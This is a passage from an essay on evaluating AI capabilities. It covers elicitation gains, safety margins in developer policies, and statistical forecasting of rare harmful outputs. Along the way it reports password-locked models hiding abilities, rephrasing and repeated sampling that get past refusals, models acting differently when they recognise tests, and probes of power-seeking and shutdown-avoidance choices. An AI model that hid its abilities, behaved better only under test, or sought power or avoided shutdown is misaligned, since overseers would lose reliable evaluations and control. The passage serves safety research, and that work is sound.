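The experiments support a narrower rule, that a failed prompt is poor evidence of a missing ability unless fine-tuning on good examples has also failed. The rule helps least with tasks that no human expert can do, because nobody can write the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. The password-lock experiments also don't test how much a model gains from tools and scaffolds.

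### Matching the effort to the user

AISI also uses these experiments to represent people who might misuse a model, so it does not always aim for full elicitation. Such people differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject (which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers) and the computing power they can afford. A result obtained with many cooperating copies of a model is weak evidence of what a beginner with a chat window could do.

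AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests representing inexperienced users with prompts taken directly from recordings of such users. AISI uses more specialised elicitation when the concern is a motivated, well-resourced group. Time also limits elicitation. In the scheme AISI was piloting, automated tests take a few days. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of work, including elicitation designed for that model. The most serious cases get several weeks, with extensive expert testing.

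If one example is enough to restore a hidden ability, someone with little data or money could do it, provided they can fine-tune the model. Teaching a model an ability it lacks is harder.

More effort can also lead evaluators to overestimate the model. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 50%. Chance alone moves each result by about 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 results will be about 9 points too high on average. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80% of the total for tuning methods, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score only.

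### Today's best effort as a forecast

AISI proposed that a model's best performance today can be used to forecast what later models will do with little help, but it offered no backtest. To put a date on such a forecast, an evaluator has to know how long later models take to reach that performance with little help.

The research AISI cites equates the gain from elicitation with that from 5 to 20 times more training compute. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, developers would need about one to two years to match that gain through compute alone. Better algorithms would shorten that time. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a similar lag on SWE-bench Verified, expecting simple scaffolds to reach 90% nearly two years after the best ones.

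Past results on SWE-bench give a partial check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest models in a basic scaffold with the strongest agents built by outside developers. Historically, even the newest models in the basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. A forecaster who expected them to match it would have been too early every time.

The gap was widest in late 2024, at almost 40%, and has since shown signs of closing. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, scaffold developers haven't caught up with the new models, or scores are nearing the top of the benchmark. A lag measured on older models may therefore overestimate the lag for newer ones.

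The starting point of such a forecast is also uncertain, because the best recorded result may be far below the best possible one. AISI says it often has no access to fine-tuning, does not use as much compute per attempt as it could, and does not always build a scaffold for the model it is testing.

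## What models gain after deployment

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but researchers didn't describe a simple way to make it much better at arithmetic until January 2022. The method, presented in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), needed no new training. It only added the reasoning behind each answer to the solved examples in the prompt. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when the examples give only answers, but when they include reasoning, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

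They tried this on five model families from OpenAI and Google, with five sets of word problems. On GSM8K, where scores had been lowest, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Later in 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found that a model could do without the examples. According to the survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), adding "Think step by step" to the end of the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

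Both GPT-3 results come from later versions, which OpenAI had probably trained further to follow instructions, so we can't infer from them exactly what the 2020 model could have done. But each comparison used the same model with and without the reasoning, so the difference comes from the prompt.

Tests on small models would not have revealed this gain, because the method only helped models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than with ordinary prompts. Tests on easy, single-step problems would also have been misleading, since the method made little difference or did harm on them.

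Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering, scores stayed about the same as with ordinary prompts. Scores also stayed about the same when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer, so recalling relevant facts doesn't fully explain the improvement either.

The phrase adds less to more advanced models such as GPT-4, according to the survey. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, so their ordinary test scores already include much of the gain.

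### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a 61-point rise on one test with a doubled score on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on one scale by asking how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. They call the answer the *compute-equivalent gain*:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

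C is the model's training compute, and C′ is the training compute a model would need to reach the improved score without the new technique.

Step-by-step prompting improved the GSM8K score of the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters by more than switching to the model with 540 billion did. Google trained both models on 780 billion tokens, and training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The smaller model therefore took about 2.9 × 10^23 operations and the larger one about 2.5 × 10^24, or 8.7 times as many, so the gain from prompting was about 9 or more. The definition also assumes that both models made the best use of their compute, which can't be quite true here because models of such different sizes need different amounts of text.

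Davidson and colleagues worked out gains in this way from other researchers' published results. The table gives a selection.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on mathematics, facts and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
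| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
| An agent that searches through many attempts at a program (LATS) | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and engineering; over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

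Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. These percentages don't include the researchers' labour.

Davidson and colleagues don't put much confidence in any single figure. Toolformer's gain, for example, comes from comparing it with GPT-3, a model from a different developer, so part of the 20-fold gain may reflect other differences between the models. The gain from step-by-step prompting was smaller when they recalculated it with more recent models. Most of the gains are also narrow. A calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times more training compute would, but the extra compute would also improve many other abilities.

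The scale doesn't apply when a technique lets a model do something entirely new. One group connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the resulting system planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. No amount of training compute would let a model do this without the equipment, so C′ is undefined.

### How much METR could add to GPT-4

METR (2024) measured such gains directly by testing versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple website and answering difficult questions using the web. It wanted to separate the effect of OpenAI's *post-training*, the training that follows pretraining, from the effect of its own work on scaffolds.

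| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | Basic | 5% |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% |
| June 2023 release | More tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step | 38% |

OpenAI's post-training multiplied the odds of success by about 8. In percentage points, it helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own scaffold improvements raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which multiplied the odds by only 1.4 and was not statistically significant. Each rate had an uncertainty of 6 points, so the true gain could have been anything from about zero to 16 points.

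METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to greatly improve a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent. That may not hold generally, since the best public scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. METR itself expected that much more improvement was possible. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service and had not tried several obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations.

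The figure for post-training could be too high. METR spent only a day or two writing prompts for the pretrained model, and better prompts might have raised its score well above 5%. METR also left out some groups of tasks in which an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo could not solve any, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents of about that strength.

Scaffolds can also make results worse. Two open-source scaffolds, including the popular AutoGPT, did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than METR's basic scaffold did, so an evaluator who had picked either of them would have underestimated the model.

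### Compute, systems and assets

In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI classify improvements that don't come from a better model. They argue that safety rules based on testing a model before release will become less effective as these improvements grow.

*Inference gain* comes from using more compute while the model runs, as in AISI's experiments with token budgets. Goemans and colleagues cite a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters. It performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger reasoning model o3-mini when researchers had it write many solutions to a problem and repeatedly combine them into better ones. The open model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

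*Systems gain* comes from what people build around a model, including tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep gives a language model a code browser and a debugger so it can look for security flaws. In 2024 it became the first agent based on a language model to find a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about.

In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code and used it for spying. This is a better example of outsiders surprising a developer than Big Sleep, because Google built both Big Sleep and the model inside it. Neither example includes a measurement of how much the system added to what the model could do alone.

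*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with resources its developer could not test it with, such as classified data or specialised military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite no documented case, but they suggest that a government could give a model secret information about software flaws or dangerous pathogens. The secrecy makes the effect very hard to estimate.

To show that it could be large, they cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can be worth 1,000 times more training compute. The evidence for data alone is weaker than this suggests. In mathematics, cleaned scientific text alone was worth more than 67 times the training compute. The gain exceeded 2,000 times only when the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. Another figure, above 3,900 times, was for following instructions, not for specialist knowledge.

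Inference gain is the easiest of these to forecast, because researchers have begun to find scaling laws for it. Systems gain depends on new ideas, which nobody can extrapolate in the same way, although past gains give some indication of how large future ones might be. Nobody knows even the current level of asset gain. Goemans and colleagues also expect future gains from robots, from models that keep learning after release, and from the sheer volume of use.

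### The base model as a limit

One objection is that the base model still determines what any scaffold or token budget can achieve. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that widely available models keep improving, so more people will be able to reach a dangerous level of ability even if the most capable systems always depend on the best models. They want to keep model testing and supplement it with other safeguards.

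This answers the objection for policy, but the objection largely holds for the highest level of capability. The history of step-by-step prompting also supports the objection, since it did not help small models. Goemans and colleagues similarly observe that long reasoning worked poorly until reinforcement learning produced models that could use it.

Because a technique's gain depends on the base model, forecasters can't simply add a gain measured today to a forecast for a later model. A technique that fails on this year's model may still work on next year's. Davidson and colleagues leave open how compute-equivalent gains change with scale and how much several techniques add in combination. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel attempted a forecast in compute-equivalent terms, but they described it as preparation for experiments and warned that it contained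 a lot of guesswork.

### Safety margins

Anthropic warns investors in the filing for its stock market listing that some capabilities may become apparent only after release and force the company to withdraw or retrain a model (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026).

Developers can prepare for later gains by leaving a *safety margin*, which means introducing safeguards when a model reaches some level below the dangerous one. METR's example evaluation protocol includes a margin for improvements made by the developer before the next round of tests and by outsiders, particularly if they steal the model.

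Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set its safety margin in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. It called for new tests after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months, and for a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level.

Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the warning line at about 17. A model that tests just below the line can grow fourfold, to about 67, before the next test is due. Better elicitation can then add another factor of 1.5 before the model reaches 100. But a discovery with a compute-equivalent gain of 9, like step-by-step prompting on PaLM, would take the original model from 17 to 150 with no further training. (The gain on a dangerous ability might of course be smaller than the gain on school mathematics.)

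In an October 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

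The same review found that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have caused a serious underestimate. But part of the margin was covering step-by-step prompting, a technique published more than two years earlier, so less of it was left for unknown techniques.

While keeping the fourfold rule, Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that evaluators would not have to rush their elicitation. This probably improved each test, but it also gave outsiders twice as long to find something new before the next one.

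Under the current policy, in force since July 2026, the timing of reports depends on the calendar and on judgement, not on a fixed multiple of compute. Anthropic must publish a risk report covering all the models it has released every three to six months. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

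The policy requires the extra analyses for new models, but not for new ways of using old ones. If someone invents a much better scaffold for a model that is already on sale, the policy requires no new analysis until the next regular report. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so the first report to cover the scaffold could be about seven months away. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch public leaderboards, research papers and code repositories for new techniques and then retest their models.

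In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss also does not reflect tools or scaffolds, so a margin in loss alone would miss every improvement described in this section.

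### A threshold met in advance

A company can use a forecast in place of a margin if it acts before the date when it expects its models to reach a dangerous level. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research works this way, since the company can meet it by either observing or expecting a doubling in the rate of progress.

The policy defines progress as improvement in the overall capabilities of AI, not in researchers' productivity. For example, if computation and algorithms each improve threefold in a baseline year, that counts as a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean fitting two such years into one, for an increase of roughly 81 times. The new rate must be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly to its research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and likely that a continuing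 trend would bring still more acceleration.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock market filing that it had met this threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases the decision on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model, while the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading.

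Zinner compared successive versions of the filing. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred. That is a good argument for acting on expectations, because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late.

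The evidence on observed progress was also close to the threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures and thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

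Nobody outside Anthropic can properly score this forecast, because the filing does not name the future models, state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or give a date. METR saw forecasts for future models when it assessed the company, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing them. On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Unless Anthropic publishes dated figures, later results can't show whether it acted too early or too late.

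### When the weights are public

If a margin turns out to be too small, a developer that still controls its model can retest it, add safeguards, limit what users may do or withdraw it. Once the developer has published the weights, it can't take the model back, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and go on improving it. The margin then has to cover every technique that anyone will ever find for that model.

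Many people could make such improvements. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Fine-tuning with 1% of that compute would cost $500,000, and with 0.01% it would cost $5,000. Prompts and scaffolds need no training, and once someone publishes a good scaffold, others can copy it.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a developer can sometimes limit its estimate of the danger by having a skilled team play the attacker. If the team fails, less capable attackers will probably fail too. But no team can stand in for everyone who does machine learning research, now and in the future. The paper suggests that developers forecast improvements and monitor them by continuing to elicit the best performance from a fixed copy of the system.

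A margin can still cover these gains for a while. Suppose, for illustration, that new techniques improve a published model each year by as much as a threefold increase in training compute would. A sixfold margin would last about 20 months, and a 36-fold margin about three years and three months. Squaring the margin only doubles the time, and a single large discovery could use up either margin at once. The margin would last indefinitely only if the gains levelled off before reaching it, and nobody has shown that they do.

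The extra time is valuable if people use it to fix vulnerable software or to screen orders for synthetic DNA better. People can monitor a published model to learn how much time is left, and the results can make the developer more cautious about publishing the next one. But if the tests show that the model has become dangerous, the developer can only warn people.

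## Behaviours too rare to show up in a test

A released model can also surprise its developer without any new tool or prompt, because users send it far more queries than evaluators do. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries would have about a 0.1% chance of producing such an answer, but a billion queries would produce about 1,000 of them.

Near-perfect scores can hide large differences in reliability. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that the estimated failure rates of models with more than 99.9% accuracy differed by a factor of up to 2.4. One of these models failed on 0.0254% of questions, so it would get a perfect score on a 1,000-question test about three times in four.

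In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast rare behaviours from tests in which they never occur. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same query might produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. Two queries that the model refused every time in testing may differ a thousandfold in elicitation probability, and an evaluator can extrapolate from those differences.

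### Extending a line through the ten worst queries

The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful answer.
2. Keep only the ten highest values.
3. Convert each into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the fraction of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
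5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

As a formula, the line is

log(fraction of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same number, which makes the relationship a power law.

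In an invented example, the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have one of at least 0.001. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91 between these thresholds, so going from 100 queries to 1,000 multiplies it by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives the forecast for 100,000 queries.

| Number of queries | −log p | Score | Highest elicitation probability expected |
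|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |

The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 attempts for the worst query in a test of 1,000.

### Why the line might be straight

The average of many independent measurements tends to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual measurements are distributed. Extreme-value theory has a similar rule for the maximum. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) explains that if the rescaled maximum of many measurements settles into a stable distribution, that distribution must be one of three. The Fréchet distribution comes from measurements with a heavy tail, where extremely high values are fairly common. The Weibull comes from measurements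 with a fixed upper limit. The Gumbel covers many cases in between, including measurements that themselves follow a bell curve.

In the Gumbel case, the tail thins out at a roughly constant rate. If raising the score threshold by one unit leaves a tenth as many queries above it, raising it by another unit leaves about a tenth of those. The logarithm of the fraction of queries above the threshold therefore falls by about the same amount with each unit, so the graph is roughly a straight line.

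The theorem doesn't show that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel case. Jones and colleagues support that assumption with an analogy. Trying more queries and keeping the worst one resembles optimisation, and training is a kind of optimisation that lowers a model's loss along a power law. The theorem also doesn't give the number of queries needed before the tail becomes straight. A bell curve's tail still bends noticeably at ordinary test sizes.

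### Three measures of risk

A forecast of the highest elicitation probabilities can be used to estimate three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when the model answers each query once. The following invented cases, each with 100,000 queries, show how much these quantities can differ.

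| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query at 90%, all others at zero | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| Every query at 0.002% | 0.002% | 0 | 86% |

In the second case, a developer looking for a query that reliably breaks the model would find none, yet the model would probably still give someone a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

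### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, a version of Claude that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and the pretrained versions of both. They compared this method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the test scores and so relies mostly on ordinary queries.

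In a second experiment, on misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. It did so under up to 100,000 different *system prompts*, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job.

The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

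| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, and 2.4 to a factor of 250. Yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports a higher success rate, 86% within a factor of ten, but only for forecasts from about 900 queries to 90,000.

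The line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because the developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that overestimates also do harm, because they cause false alarms and send auditors to the wrong problems.

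The small errors in the fourth row are less impressive than they look, because high probabilities leave little room for error on this scale. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, the average error was 14 percentage points, against 18 for the bell curve. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

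Most of the results for dangerous substances also measure something narrower than harm. To save computation, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one specific sentence, although it could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test.

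### Ten points and the shape of the tail

Small changes in the highest scores can change a forecast a great deal. In the invented example, the top 0.1% of queries reached 0.001, which gives a forecast of 0.02 for 100,000 queries and 0.29 for a billion. With 0.0005 instead, the forecasts would be 0.006 and 0.09, and with 0.002 they would be 0.06 and 0.56. Jones and colleagues tested jumps of up to about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold jump.

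Their own results show that the accuracy of a forecast depends on which queries happen to be in the test. Averaging the behaviour-frequency forecasts from many random test sets halved the error for dangerous substances, but a developer with only one test set cannot do this.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that part of the error is a bias that differs between models only in scale. The method plots the worst of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,001 query, but its actual rarity varies from test to test and averages about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. This usually makes the line too steep and the forecast too high, which may be one reason underestimates made up only 34% of cases. Plotting the points at slightly different positions removes the bias but not the random variation.

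Ten points are also too few to check whether the tail is Gumbel. Statisticians describe a tail's shape by a number that is zero for a Gumbel tail, positive for a heavy tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 in this number between two models takes at least 1,570 tail points per model. By the same formula, an estimate from ten points has a standard error of about 0.3, so it can't distinguish a Gumbel tail from a distinctly heavy one.

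Zhou also showed that small samples can mislead. In a pilot study of the toxicity of a model's answers, with 100 tail points per condition, adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to change the tail's shape parameter by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With about 1,500 points, the difference was 0.009.

The same study gives the Gumbel assumption some support. After Zhou converted the toxicity scores to log-odds, the shape estimates for four open models were between −0.18 and 0.00. For two of them, the 95% interval was entirely below zero, and a straight line would tend to overestimate the extremes of a tail with a negative shape. The support is indirect because the scores describe single answers rather than elicitation probabilities.

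### Kinds of query that the test never saw

In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, the same model wrote the test queries and the later ones from the same instructions, so the two sets were similar by design. Real users' queries are more varied. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that produces the behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including one, while 100,000 queries in use will include about ten. The line from the example would still forecast 0.02 for the worst query, when the true value is 0.5. If ordinary queries carry no information about the unusual kind, no method of drawing the line can correct the forecast.

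Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real user prompts that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They had divided the prompts at random, so even a fair sample of real queries doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

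Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, and use the forecast's error as the loss. They block any change that would make the forecast more accurate by raising a prompt's risk. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, the training reduced the squared error about 60-fold on new tasks and lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error for one small model by a median factor of 3.3.

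Users may also rephrase a question after a refusal, which can make a harmful answer much more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used another model to rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the most effective rewording raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast that treats queries as independent draws from a fixed population will underestimate the risk from a user who keeps rephrasing a request until it works.

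OpenAI has tried to make tests more representative by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, then compared the rates with those in real use after the release. Across three releases, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

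The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the outcomes were examined. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest miss was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

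Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. With a perfect simulation, changes in what users asked would have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. That is reassuring about ordinary users over a few months, but these forecasts concern fairly common behaviours. A small change in the mix of queries could matter much more for the rarest ones.

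Models may also treat test queries differently from real ones. When another copy of GPT-5.2 read the model's transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its elicitation probabilities on that test will be too low, and a forecast made by extending a line through them will contain the same error. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem because they look like real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying conversations as an addition to targeted tests and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

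### Success over repeated attempts

A determined user can also send the same query again and again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For any single query, this chance rises from near zero to near one within a fairly narrow range of k. The average over many queries rises much more slowly, as three invented queries show.

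| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.995% | 10% | 70% |

The average over many queries can follow a power law in the number of attempts, k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens exactly when the number of queries with a per-attempt success probability of p also follows a power law as p approaches zero. The share of queries that have not yet succeeded then shrinks in proportion to k^(−α) once k is large, according to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), just as loss falls with compute in a scaling law with no floor.

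A forecaster can use the formula above to predict success over many attempts from the results of a few. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one approach, which fits a beta distribution (a flexible curve) to the measured success rates and averages the formula over that distribution. The forecast depends mainly on queries with p close to zero, and a few attempts reveal very little about those.

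Angell and colleagues measured the effect by sending 313 harmful requests to each of five open models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so the two models would have looked equally safe in a test with one answer per request. The safest model, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 18%.

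Another model judged the answers, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to succeed through those errors alone. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge made such errors much less often, at least on Olmo's answers. An error rate of about one in 50,000 would be enough on its own to bring Olmo's figure to 18%.

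### Making rare failures common enough to count

Evaluators can avoid some extrapolation by making failures more frequent in a controlled way. Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They steered a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

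Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer will appear about 50 times, and each appearance counts as 0.001. Dividing the total of 0.05 by 500 gives the correct probability for the original, 0.0001. The answer would most likely not have appeared at all in 500 samples from the original. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

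Estimates that take less compute could replace the single harmful sentence on which Jones and colleagues mostly relied. Angell and colleagues took a step towards this by using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, with good results. But this was an easy test, because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

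In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model shows rare behaviour, using only its answers. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generate variations on them, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, a prompt that survives four rounds is in the worst 0.01%, so the evaluator knows how rare the extreme cases are. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers. But the prompts are strings of words drawn from another model's vocabulary, and the results varied greatly with the choice of that other model. They therefore recommend using the figures to compare models, not to estimate how often real users will see the behaviour.

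Another reason Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation is that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test. This risk matters little when the failure is an overlong answer, but more when an agent has access to real systems.

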